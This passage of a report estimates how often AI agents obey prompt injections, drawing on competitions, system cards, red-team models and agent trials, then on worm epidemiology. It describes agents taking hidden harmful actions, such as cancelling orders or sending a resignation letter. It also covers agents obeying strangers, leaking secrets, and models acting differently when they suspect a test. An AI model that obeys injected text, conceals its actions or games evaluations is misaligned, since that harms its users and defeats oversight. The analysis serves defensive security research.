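After counting injected instructions, Khodayari and colleagues tested whether models obeyed them. They picked 100 differently worded instructions at random, took one page containing each, and asked 13 models to summarise the page. Each model received every page in four formats, for a total of 5,200 trials, and the researchers checked every reply by hand. The models followed the injected instruction in 81 trials, or about 1.6%.

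The page's format made a large difference. Models obeyed 3.9% of the time when they received plain text, 1.1% when they received the page's HTML code or a structured snapshot of the page as a browser displays it, and 0.2% when they received the server's whole response. Most of these instructions are invisible to human readers. The page's code shows that they are hidden, but in plain text they look like any other sentence. About a fifth of the HTML trials ended in errors because the page was too long for some models. Leaving those trials out would raise the HTML rate only from 1.1% to about 1.4%, so errors explain little of the gap between HTML and plain text.

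Small models obeyed most often, 8% of the time on plain text and 4.2% across all formats. The commercial models obeyed in five of 800 trials across all formats, or 0.6%, and with so few successes the true rate could easily be half or double that. They also pointed out the injection in a quarter of their trials, compared with 5% for the small models. In six trials, though, a model warned about the instruction and still followed it.

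These rates are a poor guide to how often such text would compromise an agent. The models had no tools, so obeying an instruction could only spoil their answer, for example by making them return random numbers instead of a summary. The sample also gave every wording equal weight, although an agent would meet the widely copied ones more often. No one seems to have measured how often instructions found on the web lead a working agent to take an action such as sending a file or adding an item to a shopping basket.

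### People competing for prizes

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results of the public competition that CAISI summarised, a large test with human attackers. Gray Swan, a security company, ran the competition with several AI developers and government institutes, and 464 people competed for a share of $40,000. Each scenario gave an agent an ordinary job, such as checking for urgent emails, and let the participant write one piece of text that the agent would read while doing it. In most scenarios, the text had to make the agent take a particular harmful action and leave no sign of it in its final reply.

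Injected instructions worked in 8,648 of 271,588 attempts, or 3.2%. Across thirteen models, the success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It was 4.8% for agents that called tools, for example to shop or manage email, 3.1% for agents that operated a graphical interface, and 2.5% for coding agents.

These figures understate how often agents obey injected instructions because they count only attacks that the agent also conceals. An agent that takes the harmful action and then tells its user is still compromised. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and only about half of those also met the conditions for the final reply. The most resistant models took the harmful action in 1 to 3% of attempts.

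More capable models were not reliably safer. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 scored similarly on a test of graduate-level science, but attackers succeeded almost twice as often against Gemini. Dziemian and colleagues think how a developer trains its models matters more than how capable they are.

Gray Swan has since repeated the competition. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists rounds up to August 2026 and a three-week contest against agents as companies actually offer them. From the rounds in the first half of 2026, Gray Swan selected 1,804 attacks that had worked against several models and tried them on newer models.

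Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety report for Claude Fable 5.1, shows that attackers succeeded against that model 0.1% of the time with one attempt and 1.0% of the time with 15. The figures for Claude Opus 5 were 0.4% and 4.8%. With 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 9.2% of the time against Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from another company, and between 24% and 53% of the time against most of the others. The comparison isn't quite even, because the Claude models ran with Anthropic's general misuse filters but without its defences against injection, while the other models ran as their developers offer them to the public, with whatever filters that includes.

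A score like this also goes out of date. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, Opus 5 had scored 2.0% after 15 attempts on an earlier version of the same test. By September its score had more than doubled, after Gray Swan added 670 attacks and nine scenarios. The new attacks may not fully explain the increase, because in the September run Anthropic's filters passed some requests to an older model.

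### Attackers that are themselves models

OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes an internal model that the company trained to attack other models. OpenAI recreated the Gray Swan competition and had both GPT-Red and human testers attack GPT-5.1. GPT-Red found a working attack in 84% of the scenarios, and the human testers found one in 13%. These figures count scenarios in which at least one attempt worked, so they can't be compared with the 3.2% of individual attempts that worked in the original competition.

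OpenAI also tried GPT-Red on a live AI agent that manages a vending machine in the company's office. GPT-Red achieved all three of its goals, getting the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order. GPT-Red had been able to practise on a simulation of the machine, whereas a stranger would first have to build their own simulation.

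OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections. One kind of direct attack that had worked against GPT-5.1 at least 95% of the time now works less than 10% of the time. Direct injections normally arrive in the user's own message, though, so these figures don't describe what happens when an agent reads a web page. On several tests of indirect injection, in browsing and in software tools, OpenAI reports scores above 97%, so the failure rate could still be almost 3%, or nearly 60 times the 0.05% for direct injections.

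Training against one attacker may not protect a model from a different one, so OpenAI keeps building new ones. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an earlier automated attacker, which found weaknesses in OpenAI's browser agent that neither human testers nor outside reports had turned up. In one demonstration, a user asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, and the agent instead sent the user's chief executive a letter of resignation. The attacker could read the agent's private reasoning, which OpenAI doesn't show to outsiders. OpenAI hopes this advantage will let it find weaknesses first, but it considers prompt injection "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

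### Browsing, using a screen and writing code

Anthropic publishes the most detailed figures for agents at work, including the number of attempts and results with its safeguards on and off. The table gives its September 2026 results for three models. The browser test used attacks that testers had developed against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7. In the other tests, Gray Swan's automated attacker had trained on the test scenarios. The safeguards are software that checks what the agent reads for injected instructions and, in the browser test, also checks the agent's actions.

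| Test | Model | Attempts that worked, safeguards off | Attempts that worked, safeguards on | Scenarios breached, off | Scenarios breached, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser, 110 scenarios, 10 attempts each | Fable 5.1 | 2.64% | 0% | 10 | 0 |
| | Opus 5 | 2.09% | 0% | 7 | 0 |
| | Sonnet 5 | 0.28% | 0% | 2 | 0 |
| Computer use, 14 scenarios, 200 attempts each | Fable 5.1 | 0.07% | 0.07% | 2 | 2 |
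| | Opus 5 | 0.18% | 0.18% | 1 | 1 |
| | Sonnet 5 | 2.25% | 1.46% | 4 | 4 |
| Coding, earlier attacker, 40 scenarios, 200 attempts each | Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 2.05% | 31 | 18 |
| | Opus 5 | 2.68% | 0.39% | 27 | 11 |
| | Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 0.09% | 7 | 5 |
| Coding, stronger attacker, 40 scenarios, 200 attempts each | Fable 5.1 | 56.87% | 12.80% | 38 | 36 |
| | Opus 5 | 90.93% | 18.21% | 40 | 40 |
| | Sonnet 5 | 19.47% | 15.76% | 36 | 35 |

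Opus 5 resisted 97% of attempts in one coding test and 9% in the other. The tests used the same 40 scenarios and differed only in the attacker, which Gray Swan had trained for longer and on more varied attacks in the second test. A low success rate for one attacker is therefore weak evidence of how an agent will do against another. Anthropic calls the stronger test "highly permissive", since real attackers seldom know the exact tasks in advance or get 200 tries at each, but will use it as its main coding test from now on.

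The safeguards helped most in the browser test, where no attack got past them. They made almost no difference to Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 in computer use, where hardly any attacks succeeded even without them. In the harder coding test, they cut the success rate of attacks on Opus 5 by four fifths, but at least one attack still succeeded in every scenario.

The figures for Fable 5.1 include responses from a different model. Anthropic's filters send requests that look like hacking or dangerous biology to an older Claude model, and in the harder coding test, every successful attack counted against Fable 5.1 was on Opus 4.8. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a compromise. However, the filters may well have diverted the most dangerous attacks, so Fable 5.1 might have done worse if it had faced them all.

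The "off" columns fit an unprotected agent better, though they still flatter it a little, because Anthropic's general filters stayed on.

Other companies publish less. VentureBeat, a technology news site, compared the safety documents for Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Google's Gemini 3 models. It found that OpenAI reported only one injection score, for agents connected to outside apps, and gave no figures for repeated attempts. Google had published no injection rate, so outside tests such as Gray Swan's are the main way to compare its models with the others.

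### What repeated attempts add

A small chance of success per attempt adds up quickly if an attacker can keep trying. Suppose every attempt has the same probability *p* of working, whatever happened before. The probability that *n* attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the probability that at least one works is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. Opus 5's rate in the earlier coding test was 2.68% per attempt. At that rate, an attacker would have a 24% chance of getting in within 10 attempts, 93% within 100 and 99.6% within 200.

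If the chance of at least one success within the 200 attempts were 99.6%, the attack should have succeeded in nearly all of the 40 scenarios, but it succeeded in only 27. The calculation wrongly treats the attempts as independent.

One reason is that scenarios differ. An average of 2.68% can include some scenarios where attacks often work and others where they never do, however many times the attacker tries. In the computer-use test, Opus 5 obeyed the injected instructions five times in 2,800 attempts, all in the same scenario. The attempts also resemble each other. One attacker tends to try variations on a few ideas against a model that doesn't change between tries, so if one attempt fails, the next will probably fail for the same reason.

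VentureBeat reports that in a computer-use test of an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, a single injection attempt worked 17.8% of the time without safeguards, and the chance of at least one success rose to 78.6% by the 200th attempt. If the attempts had been independent, eight would have been enough to reach that level. With safeguards on, the chance still reached 57.1%.

Learning has the opposite effect, because attackers can reuse what works. In the first Gray Swan competition, attacks on several models began to succeed more often at some point between 4,000 and 9,000 attempts, and Dziemian and colleagues suspect that participants were reusing effective approaches they had found. Over the whole competition, successes rose roughly in line with attempts, as they would if attempts were independent. However, the organisers removed only exact duplicates, so lightly edited copies of a working attack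 counted as new successes.

The risk to an agent that reads the web depends partly on whether it sees the same injected text again or a new one. If a shopping agent ignores the comment about mustard today, it will probably ignore the same comment tomorrow. Unrelated texts by different people are closer to independent attempts. The Gray Swan benchmark uses attacks from many people, and Opus 5's rate of 4.8% after 15 attempts is not far below the 5.8% that the formula gives from its single-attempt rate of 0.4%.

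The same dependence makes agents that run the same model likely to fail together, because a comment that works on one shopping agent will tend to work on the others. As Anthropic points out, an attacker can send one email to a thousand inboxes without choosing a victim. Not every agent would obey it, because models' replies vary from one run to the next. When Dziemian and colleagues repeated successful attacks on the same model, some failed the second time, though for the Claude and GPT models at least half worked again. How often one compromised agent compromises another is a separate measurement, since the injected text then comes from an agent instead of a web page.

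### Why a test score is not a rate in the world

Every test is designed so that the agent reads the attack. Anthropic chose its browser scenarios with this in mind, and in the Gray Swan competition the injected text was always in the last thing the agent read before acting. The scores therefore don't measure how often an agent would encounter an attack. A model that obeys 2% of these injected instructions would be compromised on far fewer than 2% of the pages it visits.

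The success rate depends as much on the choice of attacks as on the choice of model. In the competition, 8.5% of all attempts against Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded. When Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 attacks that had already worked against at least one model, 45% succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro. For Opus 4.5, the rate rose from 0.5% to 2.5%. Benchmarks normally consist of attacks that have already worked somewhere, which raises the success rates they report.

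The injected instructions an agent reads on the web vary in how well they work. Suppose that 99 of every 100 are pranks, which the agent obeys 0.6% of the time, and one comes from a skilled attacker, whose instructions it obeys half the time. The agent would then obey about 1.1% of the injected instructions it reads, and almost half of those it obeyed would be the skilled attacker's. A small change in this mixture would alter the overall rate more than most improvements to the model would, but none of the tests measures the mixture.

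Attackers in tests also know more than most people who plant instructions on the open web. Participants in the competition could see the agent's conversation and knew which action they had to cause. Someone who leaves a comment under a recipe doesn't know what the next agent has been asked to do, which tools it has or which model it runs on. For this reason Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable an agent is to a single injected text. That holds for the attackers' information, but more skilled attackers can exceed those rates, as GPT-Red's results against GPT-5.1 showed a few months later.

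Some models may also behave differently because they suspect a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), a LessWrong post by cheema, discusses Anthropic's general behaviour tests of Claude Mythos 5.2, the newer counterpart of Fable 5.1. Researchers examined the model's internal activity, and in 43% of the transcripts, up from 35% for the previous version, a judge model concluded that the model had treated the situation as a test and let this affect a real choice. These were not injection tests, and cheema complains that Anthropic says little about the direction in which suspicion changed the model's behaviour. If suspicion makes a model more careful, injection tests will overstate how safe agents are in real use.

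## How long would an unprotected agent last?

An unprotected agent that reads 1,000 web pages a day would last almost three and a half years on average, if eight pages in a million carry an injected instruction and one in ten of those instructions works. Other defensible inputs give estimates from two weeks to hundreds of thousands of years. The range is wide because the estimate multiplies three separate measurements, so their errors multiply too.

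Suppose the agent reads *v* pages a day, a share *q* of those pages carry an injected instruction, and the conversion probability is *p*. The agent then encounters *vq* injected instructions a day, and the compromise rate is *vqp* per day. The mean time to compromise is therefore 1/(*vqp*) days.

Each page has a probability *qp* of compromising the agent, so the chance of getting through *n* pages safely is (1 − *qp*)^*n*. When *qp* is tiny, this is almost exactly e^(−*nqp*). An agent reads *vt* pages in *t* days, so its chance of surviving *t* days is about e^(−*vqpt*).

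If *v* = 1,000, the agent opens a page every 86 seconds, day and night. The count by Khodayari and colleagues gives *q* = 8 per million, so the agent encounters an injected instruction about once every 125 days. If *p* is 10%, it is compromised about once every 1,250 days on average. The chance of a compromise is 2.4% within 30 days and 25% within a year. Half of such agents would be compromised within 866 days, which is less than the mean because a few agents last much longer than the rest.

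This is an illustration, not a forecast. The 10% is a round number between the 0.6% rate at which commercial models obeyed instructions found on the web and the much higher rates that trained attackers achieve. The formula also doesn't account for how long an agent has already survived, so an agent that has lasted two years has the same 2.4% chance of being compromised in the next 30 days as a new one.

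### Changing the inputs

Doubling any of the three inputs halves the expected time. The table changes one input at a time, then all the inputs that favour the agent, then two that favour the attacker.

| Case | Pages a day | Injected instructions per million pages | Conversion probability | Mean time to compromise | Chance within 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 1,000 | 8 | 10% | 1,250 days | 2.4% |
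| Light use | 10 | 8 | 10% | 342 years | 0.02% |
| Heavy use | 10,000 | 8 | 10% | 125 days | 21% |
| Only instructions to run commands or reveal secrets | 1,000 | 0.125 | 10% | 219 years | 0.04% |
| A heavily targeted GitHub project | 1,000 | 140 | 10% | 71 days | 34% |
| Commercial model, instructions as found | 1,000 | 8 | 0.6% | 57 years | 0.1% |
| Skilled attackers | 1,000 | 8 | 50% | 250 days | 11% |
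| Everything in the agent's favour | 10 | 0.125 | 0.6% | 365,000 years | Almost zero |
| Targeted project, skilled attackers | 1,000 | 140 | 50% | 14 days | 88% |

Reading speed is the easiest input to measure, because an owner can look it up in the agent's logs. It is probably far below 1,000 for most personal agents. An agent that orders groceries once a week might open a few dozen pages each time. Even an agent that is switched on all day may read little. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) ran agents around the clock and found that they rarely pursued tasks without detailed instructions from a person.

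The conversion probability can vary greatly for the same model. VentureBeat reports that none of 200 attempts worked against Claude Opus 4.6 in a constrained coding environment, while a single attempt worked 17.8% of the time when the model operated a graphical interface. At 17.8%, the agent in the starting example would last about 700 days. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives an average success rate of 3.77% for indirect injections against GPT-5.6 Sol. At that rate, the agent would last about nine years.

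An agent that resists every attack in a test could still be compromised eventually. The Decoder reports that attacks on Claude Opus 5 failed in all 129 browser scenarios of one test. By a standard rule of thumb, after *n* independent trials without a successful attack, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. For 129 trials that is 2.3%, which would give a mean time to compromise of 15 years in the starting example.

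For an agent that runs errands on ordinary websites, 1,250 days is probably too short. Most of the eight instructions per million would only spoil the agent's answer, which doesn't count as a compromise. Counting only the pages with instructions to run commands or reveal secrets raises the mean to 219 years, even at a conversion probability of 10%. The best reason to expect a shorter time is that the keyword search may have missed the most dangerous text, and Khodayari and colleagues don't know how much it missed.

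### Agents don't read pages at random

The formula assumes that each page is drawn independently from the whole web. Real agents return to the same sites, and the injected instructions are concentrated on a few sites. The 9,676 affected pages were on 285 hosts, an average of 34 per host. If an agent reads 34 affected pages on one host and each has an independent 10% chance of compromising it, its overall chance of being compromised is 97%. If the pages all carry the same text and the agent always reacts to it in the same way, the chance stays at 10%.

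Uneven exposure also changes how compromises are spread over time. Suppose 1% of agents read in places full of injected instructions, the other 99% never encounter any, and the average rate is the same as before. Among a million agents, there would still be about 800 compromises on the first day. But after 30 days, 91% of the exposed agents would have been compromised, and new compromises would be down to about 70 a day. Only 0.9% of all agents would have been compromised, compared with the 2.4% the formula predicts. For any given average rate, the formula overestimates how many agents are compromised when their exposure differs.

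Differences between tasks have a similar effect on *p*. According to The Decoder, strong attacks in a Gray Swan benchmark succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of cases with one attempt and 63% with a hundred, where independent attempts would have given 99%. In a competition run by Dziemian and colleagues, about 12,000 attempts on the same model produced at least one success in 13 of 37 scenarios and none in the other 24. An agent whose job resembles one of those 24 could encounter many injected instructions without being compromised, while an agent with a different job might be compromised by one of the first few.

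How long an agent lasts also depends on the subject of the sites it visits. Khodayari and colleagues found comparatively low rates of injected instructions on banking and air travel sites, so an agent that pays bills and books flights should last longer than one that searches job listings.

All of this assumes that agents come across injected text by accident, but an attacker can also put it where agents are likely to read it. If the mustard seller gets a page to the top of the search results for "lentil soup recipe", most shopping agents with that task may read it, however rare such pages are on the web as a whole. A comment under a recipe that already ranks highly would have the same effect with less work. A crawl counts a popular page and an obscure one equally, but agents read the popular page far more often. If an attacker managed to place one page among every 10,000 that an agent reads,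 an agent reading 1,000 pages a day would meet one every ten days and, with *p* at 10%, would last 100 days on average.

Popular sites seem to have fewer injected instructions than obscure ones, which limits this effect for now. No published study appears to have measured how often search results lead agents to injected pages, so it is unclear whether the web-wide *q* is too high or too low for an agent that mostly follows search results.

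### When the attacker sets the pace

Anyone can send hostile text directly to an agent with a public inbox. If *a* is the number of hostile messages it receives per day, the mean time to compromise is 1/(*ap*) days, and the attacker chooses *a*. Three hostile emails a year would match the encounter rate of the browsing agent in the starting example.

Irarrázaval's agent received 4,000 emails in three days, according to *What happens when you put an AI agent's email on Hacker News*. The browsing agent would need almost 1,400 years to encounter as many injected instructions. Willison (2026), a software developer, reports that the total later reached 6,000 and that none of the emails extracted the secret.

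By the same rule of thumb, 6,000 failed attacks are compatible with a true success rate of up to 0.05% per email. At that success rate, an agent would last 200 days if it received ten hostile emails a day, but only a day and a half at the pace of the first three days. So even 6,000 failed attacks can't show that such an agent would survive a long campaign.

The emails weren't 6,000 independent trials either. One person sent 20 variations in four minutes. After a few hundred attacks, the agent began to skip emails that looked like more attacks, and Irarrázaval had to restart it several times. Around the 500th email, it wrote in its memory that the volume suggested a coordinated security exercise. A single careful email might have had a better chance against an agent that had seen no attacks. Irarrázaval thinks a patient attacker who exchanged 20 messages with the agent would be more dangerous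 than one who sent 20 variations at once. Willison warns that these failed attacks don't guarantee that a more sophisticated attacker would fail.

Shapira and colleagues gave attackers more freedom and got a very different result. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers interacted with six agents that had email accounts, a chat server and largely unrestricted access to a command line. Four of the agents ran on Kimi K2.5, a model whose weights anyone can download, and two on Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers documented eleven cases of failure. Agents followed orders from people who weren't their owners and disclosed sensitive information, and in one of the worst outcomes an outsider partly took over a system. Other attacks failed, including some that used social engineering.

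Both trials used OpenClaw, and both included Claude Opus 4.6, so the software alone can't explain the difference. Irarrázaval's attackers had one goal and one channel, and the agent had explicit instructions about both. The twenty researchers could hold long conversations, pose as an agent's owner and count any kind of failure as a finding. Their study shows that determined people with direct access could compromise some agents within two weeks. They were looking for examples and didn't time how long each agent lasted, so the study doesn't give an average. Many of their attacks were chat messages, so the results provide little evidence about text that an agent meets on a web page.

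### Models for ordinary computers

Security researchers have tried to calculate time to compromise for about twenty years. *Time-to-Compromise Model for Cyber Risk Reduction Estimation* (McQueen, Boyer and colleagues, 2005) describes a model built at Idaho National Laboratory for the computers that control industrial equipment. The model estimates how many days an attacker needs to compromise a machine, based on the number of known vulnerabilities in the machine and the attacker's skill.

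The model has three cases. If the attacker already has a working exploit (a program or method that takes advantage of a flaw) for the machine, the attack takes one working day on average. If the machine has known flaws but the attacker has no exploit ready, the attacker tries the flaws one at a time, spending 5.8 days on each. If none of the flaws is usable, the attacker must wait for a new one, and McQueen and colleagues assume that new flaws appear at a constant average rate of one every 30.4 days. The overall estimate is the average of the three times, weighted by the probability of each case.

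In the model, an expert attacking a machine with 19 known flaws has a 60% chance of having an exploit ready. The expert can always write one for a known flaw, so the third case doesn't apply. The estimated time to compromise is 0.6 × 1 day + 0.4 × 5.8 days, or about 2.9 days. A novice would need 55.5 days. If the machine had no known flaws, the expert would have to wait for a new one and would need 21 days.

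McQueen and colleagues applied the model to a real control system before and after a security upgrade. The upgrade removed 86% of the system's flaws, but the machine on the likeliest route of attack still had 11 of its 19 flaws. An expert attacker's estimated time to compromise the system rose only from 2.9 to 3.8 days, because an attacker needs just one flaw that works. Similarly, training an AI model against most known injections would delay a skilled attacker only slightly if the remaining ones are easy to find.

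These times can't be compared with the 1,250 days, because McQueen measures from when an attacker starts work on a chosen machine. Most of a browsing agent's time before compromise passes before any hostile text reaches it. The model fits the agent with a public inbox better. Its third case is a useful warning there too, since *p* can stay near zero for months and then jump when somebody discovers a new kind of attack. The formula doesn't account for that jump because it treats *p* as constant.

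McQueen and colleagues say they haven't validated their estimates. They took the number of exploits available to a novice from a public website that offered 50 of them, and assumed larger numbers for more skilled attackers. Their companion paper, *Quantitative Cyber Risk Reduction Estimation Methodology for a Small SCADA Control System* (2006), extends the method to attacks with several stages, representing each stage as a point on a graph. *Estimating a System's Mean Time-to-Compromise* instead divides a system into zones and borrows from biologists' models of predators to describe how an attacker moves between them. *The β-Time-to-Compromise Metric for Practical Cyber Security Risk Estimation* is meant to correct mathematical and methodological shortcomings in the original.

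Unit 42's honeypots are a better check on such models than expert opinion, because they measured time to first compromise directly. The SSH decoys lasted three hours on average, far less than McQueen's estimate for an expert attacker, but an attacker who guesses "password" needs no exploit. The browsing agent's estimated 1,250 days is about 10,000 times as long, and no comparable measurement exists to test that ratio.

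### One agent and a million agents

A risk that seems negligible to the owner of one agent can still give an attacker a steady supply of victims. The agent in the starting example has a 0.08% chance of being compromised on any given day. A company running 1,000 such agents should expect a compromise about every 30 hours. With a million agents, there would be about 800 compromises a day, and the first would come within two minutes on average.

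Counting only instructions to run commands or reveal secrets gives a lower rate of about 12 compromises a day among a million agents. At that rate, each agent would last more than two centuries on average, but the company with 1,000 agents would have its first compromise in about 80 days, which is still a real problem. Dziemian and colleagues similarly note that even the lowest success rates in their competition would matter for agents that process thousands of outside texts a day.

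The average of 800 compromises a day doesn't depend on whether agents are compromised independently, but their timing does. McQueen and colleagues list dependence between machines among their model's weaknesses, because breaking into one machine makes it more likely that another with the same flaw will be compromised. Agents that run the same model also share its flaws. An injected instruction on an obscure page might compromise no agents for 29 days, then 24,000 on the 30th, once a search engine starts to recommend the page. The average over the month would still be 800 a day, but someone watching for the first 29 days would have seen no compromises.

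The calculation also assumes that every compromise starts with a page that a person wrote or planted. If compromised agents pass the instruction on to others, *q* rises with each new victim, and multiplying three constants no longer gives the number of compromises a day.

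## What decides how fast a computer worm spreads?

How fast a computer worm spreads depends on how many machines each infected machine compromises in an hour and how quickly people clean the infected ones. Each new victim starts attacking too, so the number of infected machines usually grows exponentially at first, then more slowly as the worm runs out of clean targets. Epidemiologists model the spread of disease the same way, and their equations fit some worms well.

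### Growth when nobody cleans up

Suppose *N* machines have the same flaw and a worm has infected *I* of them. Let β (beta) be the number of machines each infected machine compromises per hour at the start, when nearly all the others are clean. This equals the contact rate times the chance that a contact leads to a compromise.

Later, the worm wastes some attempts on machines it has already infected. If it picks targets at random, only a share 1 − *I*/*N* of the vulnerable machines it finds are still clean, so each infected machine compromises β(1 − *I*/*N*) new ones per hour. Multiplying by *I* gives the total number of new infections per hour, written d*I*/d*t*:

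d*I*/d*t* = β*I*(1 − *I*/*N*)

At the start, *I*/*N* is close to zero, so the equation is nearly d*I*/d*t* = β*I*. Its solution is exponential growth, *I* = *I*₀e^(β*t*), where *I*₀ is the number of machines infected at the start. The number doubles when e^(β*t*) = 2, so the doubling time is ln 2/β, or about 0.69/β. If each infected machine compromises one other per hour, the total doubles in about 42 minutes instead of an hour, because new victims start attacking before the hour is up.

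Over the whole outbreak, the infected share follows an S-shaped logistic curve, *I*/*N* = 1/(1 + e^(−β(*t* − *T*))), where *T* is the time when half the machines are infected. The share takes about 4.4/β hours to rise from 10% to 90%. For a given β, population size makes little difference. A worm that starts on one machine needs only 2.3/β hours longer to infect half of ten million machines than half of one million.

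### Code Red and Slammer

In *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002) applied this equation to Code Red, a worm that spread through Microsoft web servers in July 2001. They assumed that every infected server attacks random addresses at the same rate and that nobody repairs or disconnects a server. Neither assumption is exactly true, but the equation's curve came close to the number of attacks per hour that one organisation recorded on 19 July.

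The best fit was β = 1.8 per hour, which gives a doubling time of 23 minutes and takes the worm from 10% to 90% of the vulnerable servers in under two and a half hours. Code Red was programmed to stop spreading at midnight UTC, but it had run out of new servers to infect a few hours earlier.

An earlier version of Code Red, first seen on 13 July, broke into servers in the same way but never infected many. A programming error made every copy work through the same lists of addresses, so newly infected servers mostly tried addresses that others had already tried. The number of infected servers grew linearly instead of exponentially, because exponential growth requires each new copy to reach machines that older copies have missed.

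Servers with inaccurate clocks kept the second version going after its stop time, and it spread widely again on 1 August. The code hadn't changed, but β had fallen to 0.7 per hour, which gave a doubling time of 59 minutes. Staniford and colleagues concluded that owners had fixed more than half of the vulnerable servers by then.

Repairing vulnerable machines slows such a worm because it finds victims by trying random addresses. If an infected machine tries *s* addresses per hour, and *N* of the 4.3 billion possible addresses belong to vulnerable machines, then β = *sN*/4.3 billion. Repairing half the vulnerable machines halves β, even if the infected ones stay infected.

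The same formula explains the speed of Slammer, a worm that attacked Microsoft database software on 25 January 2003. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) report in *Inside the Slammer Worm* that the worm infected more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. They counted about 75,000 infected machines and thought the true number was higher. Code Red had infected more than 359,000.

Code Red ran 99 attempts in parallel on each infected server, but each attempt had to wait for a reply or a timeout. With 359,000 vulnerable servers, a β of 1.8 implies only about six attempts per second from each infected server. Slammer fitted into a single 404-byte packet and needed no reply, so an infected machine could send copies as fast as its connection allowed. Early in the outbreak, infected machines averaged about 4,000 copies per second. Each one therefore made hundreds of times as many attempts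 as a Code Red server, so Slammer spread faster despite having fewer potential victims.

*The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) estimates that each machine infected with Slammer initially compromised about seven others per minute, and gives a doubling time of 8.5 seconds. At that rate, β, the number of infected machines would double in ln 2/β, or 5.9 seconds. The published 8.5 seconds is roughly 1/β, the time one machine takes to compromise one other. The paper's doubling time for Code Red, 37 minutes, is also longer than the 23 minutes that follows from β = 1.8 per hour. These differences matter little when comparing the two worms, because Slammer was more than 200 times as fast as Code Red by both the published and the calculated doubling times.

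At its initial rate, Slammer would have spread from one machine to 90% of 75,000 in about two minutes. It took longer because the copies began to compete for bandwidth. After about three minutes, they were together making 55 million attempts per second, and new victims could add little because the network was already full. A worm's β can therefore fall during an outbreak even if nobody defends against it.

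### Cleaning up and the epidemic threshold

The equation so far assumes that an infected machine stays infected. Let γ (gamma) be the recovery rate per hour. Subtracting the cleaned machines gives:

d*I*/d*t* = β*I*(1 − *I*/*N*) − γ*I*

A machine now stays infected for 1/γ hours on average. While nearly all other machines are clean, it compromises β of them per hour, so R0 = β/γ.

At the start, the equation is nearly d*I*/d*t* = (β − γ)*I*. The outbreak grows if β is greater than γ (equivalently, R0 > 1) and shrinks if β is smaller. Cleaning also slows an outbreak that it can't stop, because it lengthens the doubling time to ln 2/(β − γ). If each infected machine compromises one other per hour and stays infected for two hours on average, R0 is 2 and cleaning raises the doubling time from 42 to 83 minutes.

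An outbreak above the threshold grows until machines are cleaned as fast as they are infected, which happens when β(1 − *I*/*N*) = γ. Rearranging gives a steady infected share of 1 − 1/R0, which is 9% if R0 is 1.1, 50% if R0 is 2, and 80% if R0 is 5. At this level, R has fallen to 1, meaning each infected machine compromises one other on average before somebody cleans it.

The share of infected machines holds steady only if cleaned machines can catch the worm again. If people also repair the flaw, cleaned machines can't be reinfected and the outbreak eventually ends. *Epidemic Thresholds in Real Networks* compares the first case to flu, which people can catch repeatedly, and the second to mumps, which leaves them immune.

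Chance matters when only a few machines are infected. If cleaning happens at random, as the equation assumes, an outbreak that starts with one machine dies out early with probability 1/R0, so half of such outbreaks would fail at an R0 of 2. A worm below the threshold can still do some damage. With an R0 of 0.9, one infected machine leads to an average of ten infections, including the first, before the outbreak ends.

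People could not have cleaned infected machines fast enough to stop Slammer. To bring R0 below 1, they would have had to clean each machine within about nine seconds of infection on average, compared with 33 minutes for Code Red. Many sites blocked Slammer's traffic within an hour, which Moore and colleagues call a quick response, but by then the worm had infected almost every vulnerable machine. Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw six months before the outbreak.

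The viruses of the early 1990s were much closer to the threshold. They spread mainly when people exchanged floppy disks, so their contact rates were low. IBM researchers tracked infections on several hundred thousand office computers for six years. *Computer Viruses* (White, Kephart and Chess, 1995) reports that fewer than 10% of the thousands of known viruses ever turned up in a real incident, and that even successful ones took months or years to become widespread. An earlier IBM paper, *Measuring and modeling computer virus prevalence* (1993), attributes the rarity of most viruses partly to the fact that they were below the epidemic threshold.

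In early 1992, news reports warned that a virus called Michelangelo would destroy data on 6 March. People rushed to check their computers and found some copies of Michelangelo, but far more of other viruses. In the IBM data, reported incidents then fell for a few months before rising again. Cleaning more machines for a short time raises γ temporarily, which reduces the number of infected machines, but that number returns to its old steady level if β and γ go back to what they were.

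β can also fall permanently for reasons unrelated to defence. Brain, one of the first PC viruses, spread when people started their computers from an infected floppy disk. It became rare as computers with hard disks replaced those that started from floppies.

### What contact networks change

The basic equations assume that any infected machine can reach any other. This was nearly true of Code Red and Slammer, which attacked random internet addresses, but a virus on a floppy disk reaches only the machines of people who exchange disks with the disk's owner. If those people mostly exchange disks with each other, the virus soon runs out of clean machines nearby, even though most machines elsewhere are still clean. White and colleagues found that such local sharing can slow growth from exponential to roughly linear.

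Jeffrey Kephart and Steve White of IBM added contact networks to the equations in 1991. Chakrabarti and colleagues explain that the 1991 model treats each machine as a point on a graph, with links to the machines it can infect. In this model, λ (lambda) is the rate at which an infected machine infects a clean neighbour through one link, divided by the recovery rate. If machines have ⟨*k*⟩ links on average, then R0 = λ⟨*k*⟩, and an outbreak can grow when λ is above 1/⟨*k*⟩.

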